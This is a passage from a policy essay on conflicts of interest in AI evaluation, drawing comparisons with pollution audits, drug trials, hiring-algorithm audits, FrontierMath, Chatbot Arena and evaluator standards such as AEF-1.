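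The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that registers auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. A compulsory levy provides most of its money, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't stop paying. The inspections are somewhat like Gujarat's back-checks, but PCAOB inspectors mainly review the auditor's records, whereas the engineering colleges measured the pollution again. Inspectors can find skipped steps this way but may miss false figures from the client. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the Act didn't remove the basic conflict.

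Psychologists have suggested that auditors can be biased even when they have no fear of losing a client. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, while the rest imagined working for another company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to decide that the accounts followed the rules. No real client or fee was involved, so imagining a relationship seems to have been enough to influence their judgement.

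In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman later tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe their own biased judgements. Participants estimated a company's value on behalf of either a buyer or a seller. Their private estimates favoured their own side even when they had clear incentives to be accurate, which suggests that they weren't simply telling a client what it wanted to hear.

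These experiments used brief, artificial tasks, and they don't show how large the bias is in a real audit. But they help explain why even an honest evaluator may be biased. An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false, but an AI evaluator deciding whether a model's half-successful attack should count as a success may not notice any bias, because either answer could be sincere. Gujarat's reforms reduced errors that were often too blatant to be unconscious, so they offer less evidence about how to correct unconscious bias.

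Researchers disagree about how much harm consulting fees do. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies that bought tax services from their auditors were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. This may be because an auditor who handles a company's taxes learns more about its finances.

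Changing auditors also has drawbacks. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and found no evidence that it increased after many years with the same firm. Most of these companies had changed auditors voluntarily, some perhaps because they were already in trouble, so compulsory rotation might have a different effect. But a new auditor has to learn the client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggested that financial auditors might need assignments of more than a year, even if someone other than the client chose them.

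### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers on how manufacturer-funded trials differ from others. Together, these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

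Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that its product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if half of the other trials had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to have a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. There were too few papers on harmful side effects to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

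The usual measures of a trial's quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored trials were about as good as others at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who used a standard checklist might therefore have trusted a sponsored trial at least as much as an independent one. But the conclusions of sponsored trials were less likely to agree with their results.

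A sponsor can influence a study in ways that such a checklist could miss. Medical Xpress (2017) lists some of them, including how the sponsor frames the question and whether it reports only favorable results. For example, a company could run an excellent trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor.

Companies might also get better results because they test better drugs. To separate this from bias, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when the same drug faced the same competitors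 without that sponsorship.

Most of this difference came from selective publication. Sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and the difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found little evidence that companies gained an advantage through dosage, length of treatment or choice of patients, though she could examine only the features that trial reports recorded. Even if every published trial was honest, doctors who read only those trials would have thought too highly of the sponsor's drug.

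In 2005, leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them, as a condition of publication. Sponsorship made less difference to reported results after that, and it also made less difference in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other things changed in the same period, so registration may not explain all of the improvement. But it directly addresses the problem by letting outsiders see when a trial's results were never reported. Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI evaluations, so the public can't tell how many outside tests developers have commissioned and never disclosed.

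Sponsors may still influence trials despite these rules. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funding. This evidence is weaker than Oostrom's because the trials tested different treatments, and companies may have been more willing to fully fund the most promising ones.

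### Does the comparison apply to AI?

None of these figures can be used to estimate bias in AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat were apparently selling reports for less than the cost of taking measurements, and nobody has shown that any leading AI evaluator does this. But the four industries show that bias can persist despite professional rules, good technique and a valuable reputation. Whether it would be worse in AI depends on several ways AI differs from these industries.

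A rating agency that offended one company could still rate thousands of others, but AI evaluators have few possible clients. The small number of evaluators is also a problem. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 34 audit firms worked in the two regions. But if only two or three organisations can test a model on dangerous biology, choosing among them at random wouldn't prevent the same developer and evaluator from being paired repeatedly. It would also be hard to find someone independent to do the back-checks.

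AI also lacks settled measurements. In Gujarat, the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke, and auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures. A persistent gap between their readings was therefore good evidence that the auditor had misreported. In AI, two honest evaluators could disagree widely. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Paying evaluators to match a back-check could also discourage them from trying a better method that gave a different answer.

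The worst harms from AI would be rare, and might come long after the evaluation. Suppose a strict evaluator approves models that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a lenient one approves models that each have a 1% chance. After 20 models, the strict evaluator would have a 98% chance of a clean record (0.999^20), and the lenient one 82% (0.99^20). Customers could hardly tell the two apart by their records, even though the lenient one accepted ten times as much risk. Rating agencies had a milder version of this problem, because companies default often enough for researchers to check ratings against actual defaults.

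Customers may not demand strict evaluations either. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code because they could die in a fire, but Scholl points out that some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked model with better features, since other people would bear much of the risk. Boiler owners in the 19th century, by contrast, had good reason to want a strict inspector, because their own property and workers were in danger. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of Germany's TÜV safety inspection bodies.

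Accurate reports also need consequences. Gujarat's worst polluters reduced their pollution when the regulator was likely to learn the truth and could cut off their electricity. If a developer faces no penalty after an unfavorable evaluation, a more honest evaluator might inform the public without making the model any safer.

Other differences make AI evaluations easier to check. A factory's emissions can change from one day to the next, so even a back-check ten days later may give a different reading when the first one was accurate. A developer can save an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator repeat the same test months later. Once a model is on sale, thousands of customers and researchers can also look for faults that the first evaluator missed, although they usually can't test the version without safeguards. An evaluator who exaggerates how well a released product resists misuse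 is therefore more likely to be caught than one who understates what the model can do without safeguards.

Factory owners in Gujarat usually had little to gain from an honest pollution audit, but AI developers can benefit from an honest evaluation. A developer that learns its model leaks customers' data, for example, can fix the fault before it loses those customers. The benefit is much smaller when the harm would fall on people who will never buy the product.

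Some AI evaluators, such as METR, take no fees for their assessments, which is another advantage over the older industries. But Gujarat's reformed system also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, and METR still needs developers to invite it. The experiment didn't test a system in which factories no longer pay auditors but can still decide which ones to let in.

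## What have past AI audits and benchmarks shown?

In the best-known disputes over AI audits and benchmarks, an evaluator examined only part of a product, disclosed a funder's role late, or let developers choose which of many versions' scores to publish. Any of these can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Nobody has shown that an evaluator in these disputes falsified results, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

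### HireVue and pymetrics

HireVue and pymetrics sell software that employers use to screen job applicants. HireVue's software scores recorded interviews and games, while pymetrics uses only games. In 2020, each company paid outsiders to check its software for bias.

Both audits referred to the "four-fifths rule" from US employment guidelines. An investigator divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate. For example, if 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.75. A statistically significant ratio below 0.8 counts as "adverse impact", which can prompt an investigation but doesn't by itself prove illegal discrimination.

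HireVue hired ORCAA, a consulting firm led by Cathy O'Neil, to audit its software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of that software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and a fairness researcher. ORCAA and HireVue then agreed on a list of improvements, but ORCAA took HireVue's word on whether they had been made.

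Pymetrics hired four computer scientists at Northeastern University, who read its source code and ran their own tests. The two audits differed in most other ways too:

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A fee of unstated size to a consulting firm | $104,465 to a university, before it delivered the report |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Documents, source code and data |
| Coverage | One type of assessment | The standard process for building models, with seven completed examples |
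| Access to the report | Readers first had to sign a legal agreement | Anyone could read it, apart from one redacted section |

In a January 2021 press release, HireVue quoted ORCAA's finding that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited assessment "a representative use case" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA's report contains the first statement but contradicts the second, describing the case as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because it expected to learn more from one. The audit also left out custom assessments, which HireVue designs around an employer's own measures of success, such as sales.

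Readers couldn't easily check the press release against the eight-page report because they had to accept legal terms before opening it, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit for good publicity. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and damaged the whole field.

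HireVue's chief executive denied misrepresenting anything. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to a broader audit, had not limited ORCAA's access, and had stated in the press release that the audit covered a specific case. O'Neil said she couldn't comment. If a confidentiality agreement was the reason, HireVue could interpret the audit in public without its auditor being free to respond. The press release announced that the two companies would keep working together, which gave ORCAA a business reason to avoid a public argument.

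The audit did prompt at least one useful discovery. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and an analysis found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, and ORCAA reported that the gap had closed.

HireVue also announced that it had stopped using applicants' facial movements in new assessments, but the audit doesn't seem to have caused this, since the company had begun phasing the feature out before ORCAA started work. By then, EPIC (2021), a privacy group, had filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission.

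The pymetrics audit had much stronger protections for the auditors. The contract, Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, gave the university "full and final editorial control" over its reports. Pymetrics could review a draft for 30 days and ask for trade secrets to be removed, but it couldn't edit the findings. It could also start fixing any problem and have the report mention the fix. Wilson published the contract and budget alongside the report in *Algorithm Audits*.

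In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain why they accepted money from pymetrics, the company they were auditing. They worried that working for free would set a precedent that excluded auditors without other income and exploited graduate students. They didn't tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run. In one test, they fed the system deliberately biased data but couldn't get an unfair model past its checks. They concluded that the code did what pymetrics claimed and produced models that complied with the four-fifths rule.

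The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question pymetrics' choice of that rule or test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also didn't examine whether the games predicted who would be good at a job, how models performed after release, or models customised for particular clients. Pymetrics picked five of the seven completed examples, at random, and the auditors assumed it was acting in good faith. They did watch one of its data scientists build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had seen was the code in use.

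Pymetrics cited the audit as evidence of its good practice. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports that pymetrics co-founder Frida Polli mentioned it while discussing regulation. She and three colleagues also co-wrote an academic paper about the audit with the auditors. That paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, says in a footnote that pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but didn't materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The disclosure is helpful, but a reader might still wonder how freely auditors can criticise their co-authors.

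Some critics thought that neither company had really been audited. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reports that Ryan Carrier, head of ForHumanity, which certifies AI auditors, refused to call either report an audit because the field had no standards. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* considered the pymetrics audit much more thorough than ORCAA's audit of HireVue, and noted that the pymetrics auditors had other income, whereas ORCAA depended on clients. Two cases can't show that funding caused the difference in thoroughness. ORCAA's method centres on interviews, and HireVue says that ORCAA chose this approach.

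### What the pymetrics audit missed

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later tested how pymetrics' models treated real applicants, using about 4 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which is well above the limit and matches pymetrics' own published analysis. But employment guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A model recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the first job, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the second. Overall, it recommends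 half of each group, but the ratio for the second job is only 0.6.

The researchers therefore examined each position separately if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, even after a correction for the number of positions tested. Some of these positions were popular, so together they received nearly 26% of all applications from Black people. Most applicants didn't report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect their count to be too low.

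The Northeastern auditors may have run their own tests correctly. They checked pymetrics' pre-release test of a model, which used past players whom the company had selected to include equal numbers from each racial group. The people who later applied for a particular job could be quite different. Pymetrics' own instructions, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, told staff to test for adverse impact separately for each position and location. The company also had a yearly process for rechecking models in use, but the audit didn't cover it. An employer who knew only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit could easily have assumed that somebody had checked the results for real applicants.

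*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, didn't respond to a request for comment. The study's researchers worried that their findings might discourage other companies from sharing data.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law requires bias audits of some automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

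Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. Auditors don't qualify if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also can't work for the employer or the software company during the audit, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. But companies still pay the auditors who test their tools, so an auditor could be independent under the law and still depend on a client for repeat business.

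Several employers can share an audit if it includes their data. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar*, Harver and HireVue commissioned audits that their customers could use. HireVue (2023) hired DCI Consulting Group, and BABL AI audited pymetrics for Harver. Sharing saves money and avoids repeating work, but it means the software vendor often chooses its own auditor, as HireVue and pymetrics did in 2020.

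The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race or gives them high scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules otherwise largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out some past data, such as particular periods, if they disclose this.

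The city's guidance also gives an example of an audit that pools data from several employers, and an audit by DCI Consulting Group uses this approach. Bommasani and colleagues criticised the guidance for not distinguishing between pooled results and results for each position, so an auditor could follow the example and still miss the kind of problem they found. Pooling can help because a small employer may have too few applicants of some races for a meaningful test.

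*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas.ai, reviews published audits and identifies further problems with data reliability, the groups covered and how the law measures bias. The firm has developed software to help employers comply, so it could benefit from better-designed audit laws elsewhere.

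Many employers have not published any audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, or about 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use automated tools at all, and those that do have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them.

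Employers have this discretion because the city's definition covers a tool only if they rely on its score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer could claim that its recruiters consider the score alongside applicants' CVs and give neither more weight. Outsiders can't see how recruiters decide, so they can't tell a lawful omission from a violation. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

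An employer that receives a bad audit result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because rejected applicants could use the figures in a lawsuit. As a result, the tools in published audits could look better than the typical tool, much as selective publication made sponsors' drugs look better than they were.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer has used. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases were only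 potential because the staff faced the same uncertainty about which employers the law covers. Still, the difference between the two counts suggests that the rules are hard to enforce consistently.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Dozens of mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them secret so that AI models couldn't learn the answers from the internet. At launch, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems.

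OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the benchmark, and it could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch didn't mention this at launch, and readers had no way of knowing it for the first six weeks. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper at about the same time.

In January 2025, Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six mathematicians who were major contributors to the benchmark had told her they didn't know about OpenAI's exclusive access either. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. The late disclosure therefore affected contributors' decisions to work on the benchmark as well as how readers interpreted the scores.

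Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

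Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But a developer that has seen a test can benefit in other ways. It could write similar practice problems, or compare several versions of its model on the real test and announce the best result. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't clearly rule out either.

Epoch planned the same kind of check that SecureBio uses, by withholding the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems from OpenAI and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. However, this check can detect only a large effect. If a model has a 25% chance of solving each withheld problem, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of:

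√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points

A model with the same underlying ability on both sets could easily score 15% or 35% on the withheld problems by chance, so a five-percentage-point advantage from seeing the other solutions would be very hard to detect.

Epoch ran its own test after OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and the model scored only about 10%, below the score OpenAI had publicized. The gap had several innocent explanations. Epoch used a newer version of the problem set, OpenAI may have given its model more computing power or better tools, and the public model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower figure, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power, but the publicity had focused on the higher one.

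Epoch has since become more open about its funding. It now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and describes which problems the company can see. It also publishes the list of donations discussed earlier. These disclosures let readers take OpenAI's advantage into account, but they don't remove it or show how large it is.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matchups. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the Arena as an academic project. They turned it into a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors and later began selling evaluations to AI developers.

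The Arena also let developers test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few favoured companies could test many versions privately and then publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covers. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing the best of many scores raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that every version deserves a rating of 1,300, but that luck in the voting gives each measured score a standard deviation of 6 points, roughly what one would expect after 3,000 votes. A developer that tests one version will score 1,300 on average. The highest of ten independent scores from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer that tests ten versions and publishes the highest score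 can expect:

1,300 + (1.54 × 6) ≈ 1,309

With 27 versions, the expected score would be about 1,312. The developer would have gained 12 points without improving its model, which can be enough to move the model up several places when the top scores are close.

The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* produced a much larger gain, about 100 points from ten versions. The scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points (100 / 1.54) to produce that gain, over ten times the spread due to luck in the example, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. A developer that releases the best of ten different models hasn't misled anyone about its quality, although it has had ten chances to find out what voters like. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly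 identical.

The favoured companies also had an advantage in data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. A developer can train on visitors' questions and votes to make its next model more popular on the site. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same rankings, so they had a conflict of interest too.

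The Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. They said they had announced their policy on private testing in March 2024, that any developer could submit models, and that the simulation was unrealistic. They also disputed some of the data on open models. Their best argument was that voting continues after a model's release, so early luck matters less over time. If a model gained 9 points from 3,000 lucky votes and then received 27,000 new ones, the combined rating would be less than 1 point too high. But this protects only readers who check the rankings later, and much of the publicity comes on launch day. Readers who know that private testing is allowed also still don't know how many versions a particular developer tried.

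Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how misleading a launch-day score can be. Meta advertised second place in the Arena, but the score came from an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation and didn't release. When the Arena's operators later tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by describing the tested model as experimental. The operators said that Meta had misinterpreted what they expected of developers, and they released more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers.

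After the Maverick episode, the Arena's operators also updated their policies to make clear that rankings should be fair and reproducible. In response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they said that if a developer had privately tested many versions at once, they would label its model's score provisional until enough people had voted after the release.

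## Do disclosure rules and professional standards help?

Most standards for AI evaluators allow conflicts of interest as long as the evaluator discloses them to readers. Some standards forbid certain conflicts. Scientists also have rules on method, such as publishing a test plan in advance, which limit what a biased evaluator can do even if nobody knows about the bias.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. SecureBio, which helped to write it, has published an account of how it meets the conditions:

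| Subject | Condition | How SecureBio meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The evaluator has enough access and resources | Requests versions with and without safeguards, and says publicly if its access fell short |
| Time | An evaluation often needs at least 20 business days | Reports how long it had, and how any shortage affected its view of the risk |
| Editorial control | The evaluator decides on its methods and conclusions | Shows the developer a draft so that it can identify confidential information |
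| Conflicts | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, which discloses its other ties | States in every public report whether it received funding |
| Disclosure | Readers get enough detail to interpret the results | Lists its tests, software and settings, and publishes corrections |

SecureBio says it follows these practices in every assessment, yet it had only four days to test GPT-6 Astra. So readers can use the 20-day figure as a benchmark, but it doesn't stop a developer from allowing less time or an evaluator from accepting it.

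The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption by SecureBio, METR and Transluce. All three have close links to the standard. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and Transluce's head of governance chairs the Forum, as NPR reported. Their adoption shows that the conditions are workable for nonprofits that already wanted them, but it is little evidence of whether a commercial firm with a demanding client would accept them.

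The developers' own guidance is looser than AEF-1, which sets a minimum. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) outlines how its member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate".

### What a completed disclosure tells readers

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much readers can learn from fairly full disclosure. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. As usual, METR took free tokens but no payment. Its team disagreed on some points, and Anthropic's redactions prevented it from giving more detailed estimates.

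A reader can therefore see that METR had far more time than most evaluators and that Anthropic chose to withhold the missing detail, but this doesn't help them check the estimate. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. According to McCandlish, METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, so an evaluator can control its analysis and still be unable to show readers the evidence for it.

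The assessment also exposed a weakness in AEF-1's checklist. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, METR answered "No", although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was accurate, because the evaluator wasn't yet an employee. Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR apparently disclosed the talks without being specifically asked. A less candid evaluator could have given the same answer without mentioning the talks.

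Bak-Coleman found several other ties that no specific question covers, including past consulting work, a recent job at the developer and a sibling's shares. He gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the researcher's job at OpenAI. For comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

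AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic could control a firm that assesses OpenAI, for instance, as long as the firm disclosed Anthropic's shares. Two American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a company that makes a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

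AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, so an evaluator that hid a job offer could still break the standard. Specific questions are still useful because an evaluator might overlook a tie or persuade itself that the tie doesn't matter, but it would have to lie to deny the tie when asked directly. The Forum could fix the employment gap by adding a sentence or two about recent jobs and pending offers. Adding a question about whether the evaluator hopes to be invited back wouldn't help, because almost every evaluator of unreleased models would have to give the same answer.

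### What evaluation reports leave out

Before AEF-1, evaluators rarely told readers how they had been chosen or paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard summary to accompany an evaluation, with six elements drawn from a review of 25 earlier papers. It then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on advanced AI systems, giving each element 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

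| Element | What readers should learn | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The type of model access, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts | 0.15 |
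| Review | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

An audit card should also justify the main choices and state the evaluation's assumptions and limitations. None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would go out of date, for example after the developer retrained the model.

The sample includes developers' reports on their own models and seven reports by outsiders (METR, Apollo and UK AISI). All seven outside reports scored zero on integrity, so the low scores cannot be explained only by developers seeing no need to say how they chose their own staff. The only three reports that scored above zero came from developers, and even those tended to describe the contracts of people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not those of the evaluators.

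These scores measure only what a report disclosed, so an evaluator could do excellent work and score zero, or score well by describing poor work thoroughly. The scale is also coarse, and the sample ends in February 2025, so it excludes more recent disclosures by METR and SecureBio. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, one of whom mentioned lack of time as a reason for omissions. A team with four days to test a model may have to choose between running another test and documenting the last one.

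Developers' reports need standards too, since many people read only the system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests, including how it ran them and how the results affected its decisions. A developer following this standard could still choose a lenient evaluator, but it would find it harder to summarise a worrying result in one vague sentence.

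### Rules that forbid conflicts

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose banning some ties between auditors and developers instead of relying on readers to judge them. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and others on the team would have to disclose theirs. The proposal would also limit how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one developer and what other services it can sell to that developer. People moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

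These rules would remove some of the strongest incentives to be lenient, including the large consulting contract in the earlier worked example. But they are hard to apply in such a small field. If no client could provide more than 15% of an auditor's income, an auditor funded only by audit fees would need at least seven clients (1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7), and there are few leading AI developers. Cooling-off periods would also exclude some of the people who know most about developers' systems. Miles Brundage himself left OpenAI in October 2024, so a two-year rule would have barred him from auditing the company until October 2026.

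The proposal also includes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are for cases where the company might deceive its auditors, and level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty between rival governments. Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest could provide only level 1 assurance if the company picked all the evidence.

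Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the procedures companies use to assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2025. It builds on their general rules for certification, which forbid a certifier from selling consultancy on management systems. A certifier must also wait at least two years after carrying out a client's internal audits before certifying the client's system.

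The main advantage of this arrangement is that accreditation bodies check the certifiers. But companies still choose and pay their certifiers, and a certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, not that any of its models is safe.

### Rules on method

Rules on method can limit the effect of biases that rules about ties can't remove, such as those from friendship, ideology or hope of future access. They do this by leaving an evaluator less room to choose a convenient answer.

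| Rule | Choice it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Register the tests and thresholds in advance | Changing the definition of success after seeing the results | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
| Report all runs | Publishing only the best or most alarming ones | Longer reports, full of failed and faulty runs |
| Release transcripts | Describing the model's behaviour selectively | Leaks of test questions, hazardous information or trade secrets |
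| Grade blind | Marking a favoured developer's model more generously | Extra work to disguise the answers |
| Have a second team repeat the work | Relying on one team's judgement | More money, time and access |

Medicine offers some evidence for registration. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined large, publicly funded heart trials in the United States. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main measure in advance, found a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 published later did. Other changes, such as better ordinary care, may explain part of the difference.

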